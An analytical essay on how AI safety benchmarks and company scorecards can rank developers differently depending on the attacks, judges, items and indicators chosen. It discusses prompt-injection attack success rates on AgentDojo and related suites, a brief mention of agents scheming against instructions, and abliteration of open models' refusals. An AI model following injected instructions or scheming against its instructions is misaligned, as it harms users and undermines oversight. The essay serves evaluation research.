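- The same Inspect Evals page reports an attack success rate of 31.4% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the printed column is right, attackers had more success against all twelve of the newer models than against GPT-4o.
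- *aiAuthZ* (2026) used the attack that Inspect runs by default on 20 AgentDojo banking cases per model, and it never succeeded against Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash.
- *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found success rates between 0% and 2.2% for seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when it used AgentDojo's ordinary kind of attack.
- OpenAI gave a thinking version of GPT-5.4 a score of 0.998 for resisting known injections, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's scale runs from unsafe to safe, the opposite of an attack success rate, which shows how easily a reader could confuse the two.
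- The three models with 100% on AgentDojo all scored 0% on InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of attack.

(Most of these results come from newer models or from different attacks, so none of them is a direct check on the twelve.)

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* entry offers less direct evidence about whether a security score of 1 means that an attack succeeded or failed. It gives 29 older models one average score each, and Command R+ comes last with 0.16. AgentDojo's original results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, show that Command R+ completed about 25% of its tasks under attack and that about 1% of attacks on it succeeded. Suppose the average is the mean of task success and the security score. Command R+ should then get about 0.62 if a resisted attack counts as 1, or about 0.13 if a successful attack does. The second figure is much closer to 0.16. For Claude 3 Opus, the two predictions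 are 0.71 and 0.32, and the actual score is 0.35. So the original data appear to record a 1 when the attack succeeds. If Inspect kept that convention, 1 minus the security score is the share of attacks that the model resisted.

Li and colleagues noticed the perfect scores and attribute them to highly capable agents following every instruction, including the attacker's. They also point out that the rankings agree across four of the AgentDojo workspaces, with a Kendall's tau between 0.76 and 0.92. But if the column is reversed, it is reversed in every workspace, so the rankings would agree just as well.

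It is plausible that capable agents are easier to hijack. In the original AgentDojo results, GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks when it was not under attack, and 48% of attacks on it succeeded. Command R+ did much worse on its tasks and was much harder to hijack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tested injections on legal work, also offers some support. Its attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and only 30.9% against a model it calls OSS-120B, apparently because that model's limited context made it miss the injected text. The two models are in the same order in the printed column. However, the attacks succeeded only 9.5% to 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, far below 100%.

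The column is probably reversed, but this evidence isn't enough to confirm it. Someone would have to check how the scorer recorded a successful attack in the version the team ran. This should be possible, because the team released its scripts and a summary of each model's results.

The main finding depends heavily on the column's direction. With the column as printed, a recomputation from the rounded scores of the eleven models with complete scores, corrected for ties, gives a W of about 0.19 (*p* ≈ 0.67). The difference from the published 0.10 may come from rounding or from how the team handled ties. With the column reversed, W is about 0.56 (*p* ≈ 0.01), and the four benchmarks agree more than chance would explain.

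Much of that agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, *p* rises to about 0.17. The rankings of the other ten models still agree weakly across the benchmarks, but with so few models this could be chance.

Reversing the column also flips the sign of the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. The published tau is −0.53, which would mean that models that resist attackers tend to break more rules under pressure. With the column reversed, tau is +0.53, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other. Li and colleagues took the negative figure as a sign that the two risks are distinct, but noted that it was not statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons.

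Some of the disagreement between benchmarks remains either way. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at 6% on AgentHarm, but on ODCV-Bench Claude breaks the rules in 12% of runs and Gemini in 45%, with confidence intervals that are far apart. A rater could therefore show a large gap between the two models, or none, by choosing between two respectable benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick is worst on InjecAgent by 40 points but second best on ODCV-Bench.

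### Changing the attack

Two tests of the same risk can also give different gaps. *On Task, Off Track* compared ordinary "fixed-target" injections, which pursue the same goal whatever the user asked for, with "near-target" injections, which aim for something close to the user's task. It ran both kinds on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the first attempt. Its near-target attacks are the ones that try to make the agent do something incorrect.

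| Model | AgentDojo, fixed target | AgentDojo, near target | AgentDyn, near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 14.7 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6 | 9.6 | 15.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2 | 16.4 | 17.0 |

On fixed-target attacks, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are 0.1 percentage points apart. On near-target attacks, the gap is 10.3 points in Claude's favour, and it is 24.9 points if the attacker gets three attempts. The fixed-target test was too easy to separate the two models, so a rater who used only that test would wrongly conclude that they were equally safe.

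The mix of attacks can also decide which model comes out ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Kimi K3 by 0.7 points on fixed-target attacks and loses by 7.5 points on near-target ones. In a combined AgentDojo test, GPT-5.6 Sol would rank higher only if fixed-target attacks made up more than about 91% of the items. That sounds like an extreme choice, but a rater who ran only the usual attacks would be making them 100% of the items. (A 0.7-point lead is also small enough to be luck.)

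The ranking appeared to depend more on the kind of attack than on the benchmark. Calculated from the table, the tau between the two near-target rankings, which come from different benchmarks, is 0.71. Claude and Gemini come first and second in both, and DeepSeek comes last. The tau between the fixed-target and near-target rankings on AgentDojo is 0.49. With seven models and several almost equal fixed-target scores, this difference is only suggestive.

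The attacker's aim also matters. In a separate set of language tasks, *On Task, Off Track* found that attacks aiming for an incorrect answer succeeded least often against Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.6%, compared with 19.2% for Claude Opus 5). Attacks aiming for a harmful answer succeeded least often against Claude, at 4.1%. Which of the two models looks safer therefore depends on whether the rater gives more weight to incorrect answers or harmful ones.

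*DTap* gives another example of a gap between models that one benchmark misses. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tie on both AgentDojo and InjecAgent. When *DTap* ran both models in the same agent software, its attacks succeeded 59.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 12.5% against Claude.

Even with the same attacks and cases, a comparison can depend on what the rater chooses to count. In the 20 banking cases from *aiAuthZ*, every attack failed, so Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash tie on attack success rate. But while under attack, Gemini completed 60% of users' tasks and Fable completed none. A suite that also scored task completion would put Gemini well ahead. Twenty cases are too few for a precise figure, but the difference is large.

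### Changing the agent's tools

Researchers can also change the system around the model, such as its tools or the number of agents. Li and colleagues describe a study of scheming, which means agents pursuing their own goals against their instructions. Removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. In another study they describe, which used a code-safety benchmark, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time when a central coordinator managed several agents.

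These results measure how often agents misbehave, not the gap between developers. Removing a tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%, which leaves very little room for models to differ, so a rater who removed it would probably find little difference between developers. The gaps would stay the same if removing the tool lowered every model's rate by the same amount.

Li and colleagues also argue that more realistic benchmarks find more unsafe behaviour. For example, OpenAgentSafety gives agents real tools and found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the vulnerable tasks. They contrast it with ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools and the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. But the two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from realism. A better test would run the same models on the same tasks with both real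 and imitated tools.

### Changing the judge or the mix of items

A rater can also keep the same answers and change how a judge model marks them. Zhang tested twelve versions of the judge's instructions for HarmBench, and the resulting rankings of the models had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89. If there are no ties, two rankings with a tau of 0.89 put almost 95% of pairs of models in the same order. Most of the changes in rank were in the middle of the table.

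So in some of the comparisons above, changing the judge's instructions affected the ranking less than changing the benchmark did. Zhang kept the same judge model, though, and a different one might have changed the order more. Judge models also tend to favour their own output, and Li and colleagues give figures of 5% to 7% for this bias. That would be enough to explain GPT-5.4's two-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentHarm, where GPT-5.4 was the judge. ODCV-Bench uses a panel of judges and reduces this problem by leaving out any judge from the same family as the model being scored.

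Some answers are neither a clear refusal nor clear help, and the rater has to decide what to do with them. Small models may produce many of these, because they are more likely to ramble or misunderstand the request. Here is a made-up example with 100 harmful requests:

| Developer | Refuses | Complies | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 88 | 10 | 2 |

If unclear answers count as safe, A scores 95% and B scores 90%. If they count as unsafe, A scores 80% and B scores 88%, so B is ahead. Leaving them out gives A 94% and B 90%, but A's score comes from only 85 requests and B's from 98. Each rule is defensible. An unclear answer does no harm if the model failed to understand the question, but it might do some if the rambling contains useful information. If a rater publishes only the final percentages, readers can't see which rule was used.

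The subjects of the items matter in a similar way. *BenchHub* (2025) pooled questions from many existing capability benchmarks, sorted them by subject, and found that models' performance varied considerably by subject. Two raters could therefore draw different mixes from the same pool and get different rankings. *BenchHub* did not study safety, but results on safety benchmarks can be just as uneven. In *DTap*, attacks that sent confidential emails to the wrong person succeeded up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2, while attacks that tried to make agents discriminate succeeded less often. A developer whose models handle email badly would prefer a benchmark with more questions about discrimination.

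### Choosing from a larger collection

Larger collections of benchmarks let researchers try out many possible suites, as Sha and Zhao did by reweighting six capability benchmarks in *BenchScope*. Roque and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how often a chosen subset can make a method look best. If an author can pick any three datasets, the number in many forecasting papers, seven of their thirteen methods can come first and twelve can reach the top three. Even with six datasets, ten of the thirteen can still reach the top three. (Their text says that there were thirteen datasets in total, but their table lists fourteen.)

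The methods with the most erratic results gained the most from the choice of datasets. Informer and TCN, two of these methods, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Choosing the right datasets could put Informer first on a suite of up to five and TCN first on a suite of up to six. In those suites, each beat NHITS, which had one of the two best median ranks across the whole collection. Another method, ETS, had an equally good median rank and varied much less.

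The same thing could happen with AI developers. A company whose models are very good at some safety tests and very bad at others gives a rater more freedom than one whose models are mediocre at everything. Llama 4 Maverick would be easy to promote or attack using the four benchmarks from Li and colleagues, because it has the worst score on one and the second-best on another.

Neither the forecasting study nor *BenchScope* measures safety. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets, so the word does not imply dishonesty in their paper. Their percentages also depend on comparing thirteen methods that were often close in quality. In a safety comparison between one careful developer and one careless one, the choice of tests would be much less likely to change the ranking.

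### Gaps that survive a change of test

Some changes to a test hardly affect the ranking. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses language models to write new tests of whether AI-generated code is secure. Benchmarks built with different sets of models ranked the tested models almost alike, although a benchmark written with one company's models could easily have favoured that company. However, all of these benchmarks followed the same procedure and tested the same kind of risk, so a benchmark about fraud or prompt injection might rank the models differently.

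Large gaps within a single kind of risk are the most likely to survive a change of judge or tasks. DeepSeek V3 stayed at the bottom of HarmBench however Zhang worded the judge's instructions, and the best and worst models for near-target injections were the same on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A lead of a few points, like those between most models on AgentHarm, could easily disappear or reverse with another judge or another sample of tasks. A tie needs as much caution if every model scores close to perfect, because a harder test may reveal a large gap.

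A large gap on one kind of risk is a poor guide to results on another. Llama 4 Maverick had a 40-point deficit on InjecAgent but came second on ODCV-Bench. Some weaknesses seem to extend across risks, though, as Grok 4.20 was far behind on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench.

The gap between two models' scores can change even when their order stays the same. In the original version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 7.3% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap of about 40 points. When Inspect Evals rebuilt the benchmark in its own software, using the same type of attack, the rates were 31.4% and 8.5%, a gap of about 23 points.

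## Scorecards in which experts grade companies

Some scorecards depend more on expert judgment than on tests of models. Reviewers grade a company after reading its publications, news reports about it and its models' results on third-party benchmarks. The rater chooses the questions, the evidence and the reviewers, and each choice can affect the measured gap between companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index publishes enough detail for outsiders to work out how most of these effects arise.

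### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute used 37 indicators in six domains for the July 2026 edition of its scorecard, which it calls Summer 2026. Each indicator is a question about a company, such as whether it pays people who report flaws in its systems. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in the domains that matched their expertise. Within a domain, they could weight the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

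Each domain makes up a sixth of the second average, however many indicators it has. The table shows how much each indicator would count if reviewers weighted each domain's indicators equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Share of overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
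| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, and together they would make up 12.5% of the overall score. The four indicators that report safety benchmarks, all in Current Harms, would make up 7.4%. These weights follow from putting four indicators in the governance domain and nine in Current Harms, and few people would choose them deliberately. The real weights are unknown and probably differ between reviewers.

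### Which companies and which indicators

The choice of companies can change the conclusions people draw about the industry. One of the Institute's key findings is that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", since one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. But DeepSeek was included as an exception, and Mistral perhaps only because the rules required a European company. Without those two, xAI would have been the only company to fail, and inadequate safety might have looked like an American problem. The choice of companies can't change the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because reviewers grade against absolute standards and the Institute averages raw scores.

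The choice of indicators matters more for the gaps between companies. The Institute says it focused on areas where it could identify meaningful differences between them. That is sensible for a scorecard, but it widens the gaps, just as removing the items that every model passes would on a benchmark. The Institute also had to leave out some practices it considers critical, such as spending to secure model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

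Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition, Winter 2025. The two new ones, both in Current Harms, cover major safety incidents and military use. The incidents indicator relies on public reports, so a company with more users and more press coverage has more chances to do badly. Reviewers seem to have applied the military-use indicator unevenly. The Institute reports that six of the nine companies have sought defence work, but that reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic.

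It's hard to tell how much the new indicators changed the grades. Between the two editions, Meta's grade for Current Harms fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B- despite the criticism of its military work. But in that time the companies also released new models, two of the eight Winter reviewers left, and one new reviewer joined.

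### What companies disclose

The Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies claim, and finds poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. Reviewers interpreted silence in different ways. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. Unclear answers pose the same problem in a benchmark, but the rater can at least set one rule for all of them.

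Companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey ranked higher. In Summer 2026, the five that answered took the first five places, and the four that didn't took the last four. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this split would happen once in 126 times. In the Winter 2025 edition, five of the eight companies answered, and they also took the first five places. Between the two editions, Meta began answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

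This doesn't prove that answering the survey raises a company's grade. A company that takes safety seriously may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it, and would have scored well anyway. Z.ai answered both times and still fell from 1.12 to 0.88. But the survey gives reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and the survey let other companies describe theirs privately to the Institute, which then published the answers. xAI's scores fell most in governance and information sharing, where disclosure counts heavily.

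Openness can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier, though other companies may also finish testing late without disclosing it.

Some indicators are also easier for companies in certain countries to satisfy. One is whether a company has reported to the G7's voluntary scheme on AI safety, and the evidence sheet notes that the three Chinese companies are not from G7 countries. The Institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, since Chinese companies face more binding rules and make fewer voluntary promises. Each reviewer had to decide how much allowance to make for these differences.

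### Indicators connected to the Institute's own work

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators credit companies for responding to the Institute itself. One records whether a company answered the survey, and the other records whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The index describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition. The statement is also one of the Institute's own projects, according to a list on its website below a press release by Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

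These two indicators do little to separate Anthropic from OpenAI. Both companies answered the survey, and a few staff members at each signed the statement, but no corporate leaders did. The indicators could matter further down the ranking, where Z.ai finished fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. If all ten indicators in the domain counted equally, a single grade point on one of them would add about 0.017 to a company's overall score, more than Z.ai's lead. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether these two indicators put Z.ai ahead.

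A third indicator, on policy engagement, does separate the leaders. Reviewers described Anthropic's engagement as generally positive and found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety regulation. The Institute campaigns for such regulation and, according to the same website, launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign in February 2026. There are good reasons to grade companies on their lobbying, but a rater that opposed these laws would probably have left the indicator out or scored it the other way.

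The Institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies, and it has taken several steps to keep the grading fair. It kept almost all of its indicators from one edition to the next, so it had little room to pick new ones to suit the results. It grades against absolute standards, so a weak company on the list doesn't raise the others' grades. Its reviewers are unpaid outsiders whom it selected for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The Institute also publishes the completed surveys and the evidence sheets the reviewers used, so anyone who doubts a grade can read the same material.

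However, keeping the same indicators carries any bias in the original list into every later edition. The reviewers assign the grades, but the Institute chose the reviewers, set the indicators and gathered the evidence beforehand. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel that is equally strict with every company lowers all the grades without changing the gaps between them. The gaps change if reviewers' opinions lead them to give more weight to indicators on which one company does well, but readers cannot check this because the individual grades are confidential.

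### How the choice of domains changes the lead

The published grades alone show how much Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the choice of domains. The gaps below use the Institute's value for each letter grade, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | 0.0 |
| Current Harms | B- | C | 0.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | 0.4 |
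| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | 0.0 |
| Governance & Accountability | B | C | 1.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | 0.6 |

Anthropic's average lead is 0.45. A rater who cared mostly about catastrophic risk might keep only Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, which would shrink the lead to 0.13. A rater who cared about how companies treat the public today might keep the other three categories, which would raise it to 0.77. Both choices are defensible, and Anthropic stays ahead in both.

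Letter grades leave out fractions of a point, though. Anthropic's actual lead is 0.38 (2.66 − 2.28), which is smaller than the lead calculated from letters. OpenAI came first in Risk Assessment, but the letters don't show this because the top three companies all have a C+. A rater who used that domain alone would put OpenAI ahead. Leaving out fractions can also reverse the order of two companies. Z.ai's letters average 0.57 and Alibaba's 0.68, but Z.ai has the higher overall score.

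Some of this can be allowed for. If the Institute rounds domain scores down, as it appears to, Anthropic's unrounded lead on governance is between 0.7 and 1.3. Dropping that domain would therefore cut the overall lead from 0.38 to roughly 0.2 or 0.3.

The lower half of the ranking depends more on the choice of domains. The Institute describes Current Harms as the domain that covers demonstrated outcomes instead of commitments. A reader who trusted only outcomes would put Z.ai and Alibaba, each with a C-, ahead of Meta, which has a D- there but comes fourth overall. Without Current Harms, xAI would rise from seventh to fifth if we go by the letters. (This last change is uncertain. Working back from the overall scores, xAI's average on the other five domains is between about 0.64 and 0.78, and the averages for Z.ai and Alibaba fall within the same range.)

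Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have higher grades than any of the other six companies in all six domains. They would therefore be the top three under any selection or weighting of the domains, although a different set of indicators might change that.

### Grade boundaries

The Institute almost certainly rounds down when it turns a score into a letter. The full report doesn't explain the conversion, beyond listing the value of each letter and saying that the grade boundaries follow the American system. But rounding down fits all nine overall scores from Summer 2026, the eight from Winter 2025 and the seven that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025. Rounding to the nearest letter doesn't fit. In Winter 2025, for instance, Alibaba scored 0.98 and got a D-, although a D is worth 1.0.

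The domain grades support the same conclusion. If the Institute had rounded each of Z.ai's six domain scores to the nearest letter, the scores could average at most about 0.82. They average 0.88, which is Z.ai's overall score.

One sentence in the report conflicts with the rule by giving OpenAI a C+ for its score of 2.28. The tables all give it a C, so the C+ is probably a mistake.

Under this rule, a small change in score can alter a company's grade while a larger one leaves it the same. OpenAI dropped from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions and lost its C+, which starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind dropped more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, and kept its C. The results table shows a downward arrow for OpenAI but none for Google DeepMind.

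A few reviewers could have prevented OpenAI's downgrade. If all seven graded every domain, a reviewer who raised OpenAI's grade by one step in one domain would have added about 0.007 to its overall score. Three such changes would have been enough to keep the C+. The Institute says not every reviewer graded every domain, so fewer may have been enough.

Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of the nine overall grades. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D each, while xAI and DeepSeek would no longer get an F. Neither rule is wrong, but the scores, which appear in the same table, are better evidence than the letters.

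### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in its first appearance, says the index penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. It told AFP that the Institute designed its framework for closed models and that Mistral complies with the EU's AI Act (published by Boursorama as *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*).

Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that the Institute had contacted Mistral many times but that the company, unlike most of the others, had chosen not to answer the survey. He had expected more from a European company, given Europe's leading role in AI safety. According to NDTV, he was "very disappointed" with the result. His reply explains why the Institute had little evidence about Mistral, but it doesn't address whether the indicators are fair to open models.

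The objection has some merit. One indicator scores companies on whether they prevent customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). That is much harder to prevent once people can download the model. But this indicator alone can't explain Mistral's position. If all nine Current Harms indicators counted equally, a perfect mark on this one would raise Mistral's score from 0.33 to at most 0.41, still below DeepSeek's 0.47.

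If the whole Current Harms domain were instead treated as unfair to open models, Mistral could be given the same C- as Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release open models. Its overall score would then rise to between about 0.5 and 0.6, and it would pass DeepSeek to finish eighth, still with an F. Most of its low score comes from domains that cover whistleblowing, safety plans and published policies, all of which a company can have whether or not its models are open.

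### SaferAI's ratings and the indicators they share

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for identifying and limiting severe risks from AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any company received on each criterion would have reached 54%.

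SaferAI's ratings are easier to check than the index. The weights are the same for every company, and Stelling and colleagues published all 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so a reader who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the ratings with different ones.

The two scorecards cover quite different sets of companies, however. One includes only companies with a published framework, which excludes DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. Cohere therefore comes last for publishing a weak framework, while companies that published nothing are not rated. The index leaves out Cohere, Microsoft and G42, but it grades companies with no framework. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for Safety Frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

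SaferAI's ratings and the Institute's index both put Anthropic first for its safety framework, but the two results are not fully independent. The four Safety Frameworks indicators in the Summer 2026 index are SaferAI's four categories: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. SaferAI also gave the Institute the evidence behind its ratings, so only the grading was separate. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) covered an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings together with the Institute's index and presented them as reports by "two monitoring bodies".

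As a result, the same fact about a company can count in both scorecards. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% on it, and no other company got more than 25%. The Institute's reviewers also credited Anthropic for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and the Institute told Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. If SaferAI's criteria give too much weight to job titles, both scorecards favour Anthropic for the same reason.

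They also share a view of good risk management. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* explains that SaferAI wrote a risk-management framework, drawing on practice in other industries, and then turned it into a rating system. It emphasises numerical limits on acceptable risk. The Institute likewise recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Someone who thinks nobody can yet put reliable numbers on these risks would have the same objection to both scorecards.

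The effect of sharing indicators is easy to calculate. Suppose that the choice of indicators shifts the gap between two companies by an amount with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that each team's own marking adds a separate error of the same size. The standard deviation of the error in the measured gap is then:

- √(36 + 36) ≈ 8.5 points for one scorecard
- √(36 + 18) ≈ 7.3 points for the average of two scorecards that share their indicators
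- √(18 + 18) = 6 points for the average of two that chose their indicators separately

Adding more scorecards with the same indicators could never bring the error below 6 points, because they would all repeat the original choice. Agreement among them would show that different people mark the evidence similarly, but not whether the list of indicators was fair.

The overlap with SaferAI covers only one of the index's six domains, so it affects a sixth of the overall score. The Institute's list of technical safety research also builds on AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the companies, and the index's four benchmark indicators use results from other organisations. A scorecard that drew on any of these sources would partly repeat the index.

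Both scorecards also depend on what companies write about themselves. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that a score of 100% on SaferAI's scale means a company has implemented a measure in an exemplary way. Stelling and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and note that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore do well on both scorecards by having a strong policy that it doesn't follow.

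*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading frameworks from A to F. As Stelling and colleagues point out, the paper does not apply the rubric to the companies' frameworks. If a new panel used it and also put Anthropic first, that would be better evidence that the result doesn't depend on SaferAI's list of indicators. But the panel would still be reading the companies' own documents, so it could not tell whether the companies keep their promises.

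## Safety indices computed from model tests

Raters who test models directly depend less on companies' accounts of their own conduct. They give every model the same requests or tasks, score the responses and usually average the results into an index. A formula replaces the reviewers' judgment, but someone still has to choose the tests, the weights and which version of each model to run.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

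Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with five evaluations. Four are the company's own versions of the public benchmarks FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether a model keeps refusing when users try common ways to get around its refusals.

The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. Call a model's refusal rate on the harmful requests *R* and its rate of answering the harmless ones *C*. If the company uses an ordinary weighted average, the score is

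*wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*

with *w* above one half, since refusals carry more weight. Suppose *w* is two-thirds. A model that refuses everything then scores 67 and a model that answers everything scores 33, whereas equal weights would give both of them 50. One extra point of refusals makes up for two lost points of helpfulness, so the weighting favours developers whose models decline when in doubt.

The index covers only some of the enterprise risks that Artificial Analysis listed alongside it. The list has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index tests parts of two of them, with harms such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. The company deliberately left out subjects such as bias and data privacy. This makes the scoring more reliable, and some of those subjects would have been hard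 to cover anyway. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the standardized data needed to track fairness and privacy over time does not exist.

The omissions still matter when comparing developers, because a model loses no points on this index for flattering its users, deceiving them or steering them with dark patterns (manipulative design). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of tests from another company, does measure these behaviors. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on dark patterns and 17.0% on sycophancy, where lower is better.

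Besides NVIDIA and Microsoft, 24 organisations supported the work on the list of risks. At least six of them also develop models: AI21, Inflection, NAVER, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Reflection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers are not partners. Scale is a partner, and Scale Labs runs the original FORTRESS leaderboard, so one partner helped define the risks and supplied one of the tests for them. It isn't obvious that this benefits the partners, since several release open-weight models, which the index tests under less favourable conditions than closed ones.

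### A product against a bare model

Artificial Analysis tests closed models with their developers' filters and open-weight models without any, because a motivated user would encounter them that way. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that honest users also have a reason to want unfiltered results, since a business that hosts an open model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

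The argument against this approach is that the model and the filter both differ at once. Suppose that closed model A refuses 80% of harmful requests on its own and open model B refuses 85%. A's developer adds a filter that catches 60% of the harmful requests A would have answered.

| Comparison | A refuses | B refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both without a filter | 80% | 85% | B leads by 5 |
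| A with the filter, B without | 92% | 85% | A leads by 7 |
| Both with the same filter | 92% | 94% | B leads by 2 |

The middle row is right for claims about what an attacker can get, but wrong for claims about which developer trained its model more carefully. It may also mislead a business choosing between two hosted services.

The motivated-user argument would also justify a harsher test, because someone who can leave off a filter can also remove a model's trained refusals, a procedure called abliteration. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that open models are vulnerable to this and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. If raters tested open models with the refusals removed, nearly all of them would probably score close to zero, and the index would no longer separate careful open developers from careless ones. Testing the bare model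 with its refusals intact is a compromise, harsher than what a customer of a hosted service gets but milder than what a determined attacker can arrange.

Artificial Analysis partly addresses this. It charts open-weight models separately, so they are compared with each other, and its launch article examines whether refusals came from the developer's service or from the model. But that breakdown can't recover the first row of the table, because when a service blocks a request, nobody sees what the model would have answered. Counting blocked requests as failures would be unfair to the closed model, and dropping them would leave only the requests that the filter let through. A rater needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model without the filter.

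### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, introduced a quite different index, the Risk Index, in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in late 2025. The index is the simple average of six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer.

| Test | What raises the risk score | What the test rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Useful answers to biology questions that could serve good or bad ends | Refusal |
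| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to jailbreaks | Refusal under attack |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | More confidence than the model's accuracy justifies | Honesty about uncertainty |
| MASK | Deliberately false answers under pressure | Honesty |
| Machiavelli | Deceiving and exploiting others in text-based scenarios | Restraint |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games | Restraint |

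This index gives refusal, honesty and restraint a third of the weight each. A developer whose models refuse dangerous requests but lie under pressure would therefore score much higher on the Artificial Analysis index than on this one.

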